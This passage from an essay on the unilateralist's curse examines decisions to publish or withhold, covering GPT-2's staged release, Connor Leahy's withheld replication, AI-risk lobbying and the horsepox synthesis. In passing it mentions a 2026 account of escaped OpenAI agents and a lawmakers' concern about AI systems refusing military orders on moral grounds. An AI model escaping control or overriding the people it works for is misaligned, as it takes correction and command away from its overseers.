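Suppose five of the ten groups are careful, and the other five make errors twice as large. If all ten are naive, at least one will publish a harmful warning of value −1 in 93% of cases. If the five careful groups always abstain, the figure falls only to 84%, and any warning will come from a less careful group. The careful groups would do more good by checking the finding and publishing what they learned, even if they concluded there was nothing to worry about.

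If all ten groups abstain, none of them issues a mistaken warning, but the company then chooses what its customers and regulators hear about the model. Similarly, when safety groups stay out of a debate over a bill because they can't agree on it, lawmakers still decide, based on what they hear from everyone else.

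## What past decisions to hold back in AI safety show

Few people in AI safety have publicly explained why they held back. OpenAI and a student in Munich both gave their reasons in 2019, when each decided not to publish a version of the same language model.

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs on many subjects. It published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (numbers adjusted in training), and held back the largest, with 1.5 billion. OpenAI feared people would use the largest version to mass-produce spam, misleading news and fake accounts. In the announcement, which *The Hacker Learns to Trust* quotes, OpenAI also said that it wasn't sure the decision was right and that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what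 to publish.

OpenAI then released the larger versions one at a time, in May, August and November. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI staged the release to leave time between versions to study the risks and benefits.

Withholding the full GPT-2 model in February was ordinary caution, because OpenAI was deciding only about its own model. By August the situation had become unilateralist. OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. Any one group willing to publish a full-sized copy could make it public, even if the others held back. If six groups could each publish and each independently had a 90% chance of holding back, there would be only a 53% chance that all six did.

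For six months nobody published a copy of OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model. The software company Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington each adopted a staged release for their own work. AI21 Labs, a start-up, released only a version as large as those already public. But soon after OpenAI's August release of a smaller version, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published a 1.5-billion-parameter copy made at Brown University. In *OpenGPT-2*, they pointed out that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being difficult to replicate.

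OpenAI released its own full model in November and reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, and it acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had also shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. In a Cornell survey described in OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, people gave the full model's text a credibility rating of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version released in August. Holding back the full model for three more months therefore probably prevented little.

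Because OpenAI held the model back, researchers who couldn't train one themselves waited nine months for it, and other groups duplicated work that OpenAI had already done. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted on Willison's weblog, estimates that the original training took about $43,000 of computing. Five full replications at that price would have cost about $215,000, which is a small sum for the industry but not for a university laboratory.

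OpenAI may have lost more in credibility by holding back GPT-2. Many people dismissed the decision as a publicity stunt, and some still do. Thickstun, in *Be skeptical of OpenAI’s rogue hacker agent story*, cites GPT-2 as a reason to distrust the company's 2026 account of its escaped agents. If a company's first warning looks exaggerated, people may discount a later, accurate one.

OpenAI mainly wanted to set a precedent. Its policy director, Jack Clark, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and would have to create them if none existed. By November other developers had released larger models than GPT-2, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field a complete test case. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, applauded the gradual release but questioned whether it needed so much fanfare.

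The test showed how hard it is to consult the other people who could act. OpenAI's staff often didn't know whom to approach at another organisation, and both sides had to talk candidly about unreleased systems. Such a delay also loses its effect over time. By January 2026 Karpathy could train a model of GPT-2's ability in about three hours for $73. Developers still withhold models, as Anthropic did in April 2026, but it's hard to tell whether they would have done so without GPT-2's example.

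### The student who changed his mind

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, spent about 200 hours and €600–800 making his own copy of GPT-2, using free computing from Google. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he announced that he would publish it on 1 July 2019 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He also wrote a long essay defending the plan and asked readers to prove him wrong.

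Three OpenAI employees talked to Leahy for an hour and weakened some of his arguments, but they didn't persuade him to hold back his model. Buck Shlegeris, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then persuaded him with an argument that hardly depended on GPT-2. Shlegeris argued that somebody would eventually build a truly dangerous system, and that by then researchers would need to be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns. He added that people would stop delaying releases for safety if they only got ridiculed or overtaken for it. Six days after his essay, Leahy announced that he would not release the model.

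*The Hacker Learns to Trust* presents this as a good way to avoid the unilateralist's curse, and Leahy did follow Bostrom and colleagues' first recommendation, to share one's reasoning before acting. He then gave way to a serious concern held by some informed people, which is closer to the rule that 80,000 Hours suggests than to following a majority. He still stood by most of his original case and thought that perhaps most of the people who had contacted him supported publication, so a vote among them might have favored it.

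One reader thought Leahy should have emailed OpenAI privately instead of issuing a public ultimatum, but Shlegeris said he wouldn't have talked to Leahy if the plan hadn't been public. Announcing a deadline publicly can reach the person with the best objection, but if that person doesn't see the announcement, the release goes ahead.

Leahy's restraint made little direct difference. His copy was much weaker than the original, scoring 43.8 on one standard test of predicting text where GPT-2 scored 18.7 (lower is better). In his *Addendum* he judged his copy no more dangerous than the smallest version OpenAI had released, though he thought somebody might use it as a shortcut to a better one. He had already published his code and a model slightly larger than OpenAI's medium version. One commenter called his restraint purely symbolic and suspected that attention from well-known researchers had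 won Leahy over.

Leahy lost little by giving up a weak model, so the case doesn't show that a company with investors would do the same. He also kept trying to replicate OpenAI's models. In July 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, which at first aimed to replicate GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*. He now directs the US work of ControlAI, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

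### Warning the public

Before 2023, some people in AI safety advised against public warnings about extinction, for fear of looking extreme. Two open letters that year largely ended the silence. In March, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but no leading company paused. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Activists still reproduce the statement in handouts such as *AI Safety Briefing*.

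An open letter of this kind is less exposed to the curse than a warning from one person. One optimist can draft it, but it carries little weight unless many informed people sign. Employees used the same form in 2026 for "Pacing the Frontier."

Anyone can talk to lawmakers without others' agreement. In May and June 2023, an advocate who writes as Orpheus held 50 to 70 meetings about AI risks with congressional staff in Washington. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, he writes that the vast majority of people he asked in AI governance had never talked to congressional staff. He also describes "antibodies and subtle cultural pressures" that could keep him from considering certain ideas or acting on them.

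The discussion under his post suggests reasons for those colleagues' silence that don't imply they expected such meetings to do harm. Many of them did research and had never tried to influence policy directly. Those who did try had concentrated on the executive branch, and until recently they had few specific policies to ask Congress for. Someone following the argument for holding back might still have read their silence as a judgment against the meetings.

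Orpheus found the congressional staff unusually open-minded. A commenter who had worked in Washington since 2018 thought he was overestimating their openness, partly because congressional offices hire people who are good at pretending to listen. Looking back, Orpheus would have written down his reasoning and the risks he saw and sent the document to others in effective altruism, which would have addressed the curse without cancelling the trip.

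British MPs and their staff gave ControlAI blunter advice. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez writes that when she showed them its campaign statement, they all told her nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". ControlAI kept the word, and more than 100 parliamentarians had backed the statement by February 2026. She had given 140 introductory briefings since September 2024.

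The advisers all made the same wrong prediction, perhaps because they were all guessing from the same experience of what politicians avoid. But they were predicting whether politicians would sign, not whether harm would follow, so their mistake is better evidence about political caution in general than about the curse. The statement also gave its supporters some political protection by attributing the warning about extinction to Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads. And most of the well over a thousand members of Parliament's two houses haven't signed.

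The first ten supporters were the hardest to find, because they took the greatest risk. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing their colleagues. Caviola and colleagues likewise found that people warn more readily once somebody else has done so.

García Martínez says she needs much more evidence to abandon a message she cares about deeply than to change a minor detail. That rule worked here, but it would be dangerous in a unilateralist situation, where the person who most overestimates an idea may also care about it most. ControlAI could persist without much risk because a statement that nobody signed would have wasted some time and goodwill but probably little else.

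Later evidence suggests that talking about extinction didn't make politicians avoid the subject. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea credits the group with two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. In March 2026, eleven MPs from three parties proposed giving the British government power to order data centres to shut down in a catastrophic emergency. The Commons had not yet considered the proposal when *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* appeared. According to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on Representative Min's website, each lawmaker at a congressional roundtable in April raised concerns about AI. These ranged from leaks of government data to AI systems refusing military orders on moral grounds.

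It is uncertain how much of this the warnings caused. García Martínez also credits visible harms, such as sexualised deepfakes, and the speed of AI development. Lawmakers' attention also doesn't necessarily make AI safer, and neither Britain nor the United States has enacted the prohibition that ControlAI wants.

AI safety advocacy has also faced a backlash. García Martínez reports that technology companies and investors were mobilising up to $200 million, through two political funds, to unseat politicians they considered not supportive enough of AI development. Safety advocates may have provoked some of that spending, but the industry had commercial reasons for it anyway.

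Some sceptics within AI safety think advocacy can do harm for nearly the opposite reason. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* argues that campaigning for rules without mentioning extinction can produce laws that slow AI a little but make it harder to pass the ones that would prevent a catastrophe. On this view, advocates make a mistake when they hide their main concern to seem reasonable. Orpheus has moved towards this view. In 2023 he usually listed loss of control as one of several threats, but he now thinks it is more important to explain the dangers of sudden improvements in AI.

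Warnings about a technology can also attract people to it. Thickstun argues that when OpenAI proclaims how dangerous AI is, investors hear how powerful it is. In biosecurity, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme, according to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018). It would be very hard to measure how much warnings about AI have added to investment in it, so this harm can't be ruled out.

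The fear of looking extreme seems to have been exaggerated after 2023, but it may not have been in 2018. One commenter on Orpheus's post attributes officials' sudden interest mostly to ChatGPT and GPT-4, which made the subject familiar. Advocates who waited for that moment may have lost little, or they may have lost years they could have spent preparing lawmakers for it.

### Horsepox

AI has no case as well documented as the horsepox synthesis, the usual example from biology of someone acting alone and, in the view of many experts, doing harm. David Evans of the University of Alberta and a colleague made the virus by the summer of 2016, with funding from Tonix, a company that wanted to develop a new smallpox vaccine. Critics feared that the method would help someone make smallpox.

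Evans served on a World Health Organization committee that oversees smallpox research. That November, after he had made the virus, he told the committee about it in an unscheduled presentation at its annual meeting. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist attending his first meeting, told NPR, "It was a unilateral act" (*Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety?*, 2018).

In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans (2018) reply that they had told the WHO about their research interests, obtained their university's approvals and commissioned a legal review. They also had four Canadian federal agencies evaluate the paper. They consulted more than critics sometimes imply, but the virus already existed when the agencies evaluated the paper.

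Talking to more people earlier might have made the experiment unnecessary. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a natural sample of horsepox. Evans asked about it in 2014 but didn't pursue it because he worried that old restrictions might prevent Tonix from selling a vaccine made from it. The head of Tonix told NPR that he hadn't known the sample was available and wouldn't have wanted to synthesise the virus if he had. Evans thought the two of them had discussed the sample. Esvelt (2018) adds in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* that other experts could have suggested safer ways to get the same benefits, such as assembling a virus of similar size with no especially deadly relative.

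The search for a journal fits the curse more closely than the experiment does. Two journals declined the paper before PLOS One accepted it, despite several letters urging it not to publish. A poxvirus specialist who knew Evans well chaired PLOS One's review committee of about seven people. The committee consulted no outside security experts, and everyone who gave a view thought the scientific value outweighed the concerns. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they shared a field and its assumptions. If three journals judged independently, and each had a 16% chance of wrongly accepting a harmful paper, there would be a 41% chance that at least one accepted it. But a third refusal might not have kept the method secret, because a patent application would have made it public anyway.

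Experts still disagree about how much damage the horsepox paper did. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argues that its benefits didn't justify the risks. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits* is less critical, finding that the paper would help only highly experienced people, who would still need more time and money to make smallpox. Nobody is known to have used it for that, so the harm so far is a higher risk of disaster.

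The example may also have made similar work seem normal. Koblentz (2020) complained in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* that hardly anyone seemed to care when the same company made another relative of smallpox. One team's decision to go ahead can set a precedent, just as OpenAI hoped that holding back GPT-2 would set one for caution.

The experiment is an imperfect case of the curse because the motives behind it were mixed. Evans told NPR that "someone had to bite the bullet". He said he would gain nothing personally if Tonix sold a vaccine, though he was a paid consultant to the company. Tonix could have earned a government voucher worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

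Biologists have also made mistakes by holding back. In 2013 researchers reported a new botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently couldn't neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence so that nobody could use it to make the toxin, but this kept most other laboratories from working on a treatment. Some laboratories eventually received samples of the bacterium and found evidence that contradicted the original report, including its claim about antitoxins. Lewis, Millett and colleagues conclude that too much caution can get in the way of assessing a risk. Since only the original team had the sequence, its refusal was closer to a veto than one abstention among many.

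### Judging restraint in hindsight

An uneventful outcome often reveals very little about whether these decisions were right. Suppose a laboratory thinks a certain kind of release is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 5% chance of disaster each time. After one release without a disaster, the probability that such releases are dangerous falls only from 50% to 49%, and after fourteen it is still 33%.

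The absence of observed harm is stronger evidence of safety for some kinds of harm than for others. If GPT-2 had made spam much cheaper to produce, somebody would probably have noticed a surge, so the lack of evidence of one is some reason to think OpenAI overestimated the danger. Several years without known harm after the horsepox paper are much weaker evidence that publishing it was safe, because critics feared a rare event. Even if OpenAI was too worried, holding back could have been reasonable given what it knew in February 2019.

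Successful restraint also distorts the record. Suppose there are 100 harmful initiatives and 100 good ones, worth −1 and +1 as in the earlier model, and any one of five people can carry out each initiative. If the five are naive, 58 of the harmful initiatives and almost all the good ones go ahead. A historian who sees only what people did will find that 37% of it was harmful. If the five use the careful threshold of 1.13 instead, 8 harmful and 95 good initiatives go ahead, and she will find that only 8% was harmful. Because she can't see the 50 harmful initiatives that their caution prevented, she might wrongly conclude that people who act alone rarely do damage and that the five could relax. She also can't see the five good initiatives they missed.

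People who hold back are just as hard to find. After Australian researchers accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice, and published the result in 2001, stories circulated that other scientists had quietly thrown out their virus stocks after an alarming result. Esvelt thinks biosafety committees have prevented countless errors that never became public. Historians know about Leahy's decision because he announced his plan first. A student who made the same copy and deleted it without telling anyone wouldn't appear in any list of cases, and neither would an advocate who cancelled a useful meeting with a senator.

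An organisation that holds back could make its decision easier to judge later by recording at the time what harm it fears, how likely it thinks that harm is, and what would change its mind. If the reasons are too dangerous to publish, it could leave the record with a trusted outsider. Others could then check the forecast as well as the outcome, and compare at least one decision to hold back with the actions that people remember.
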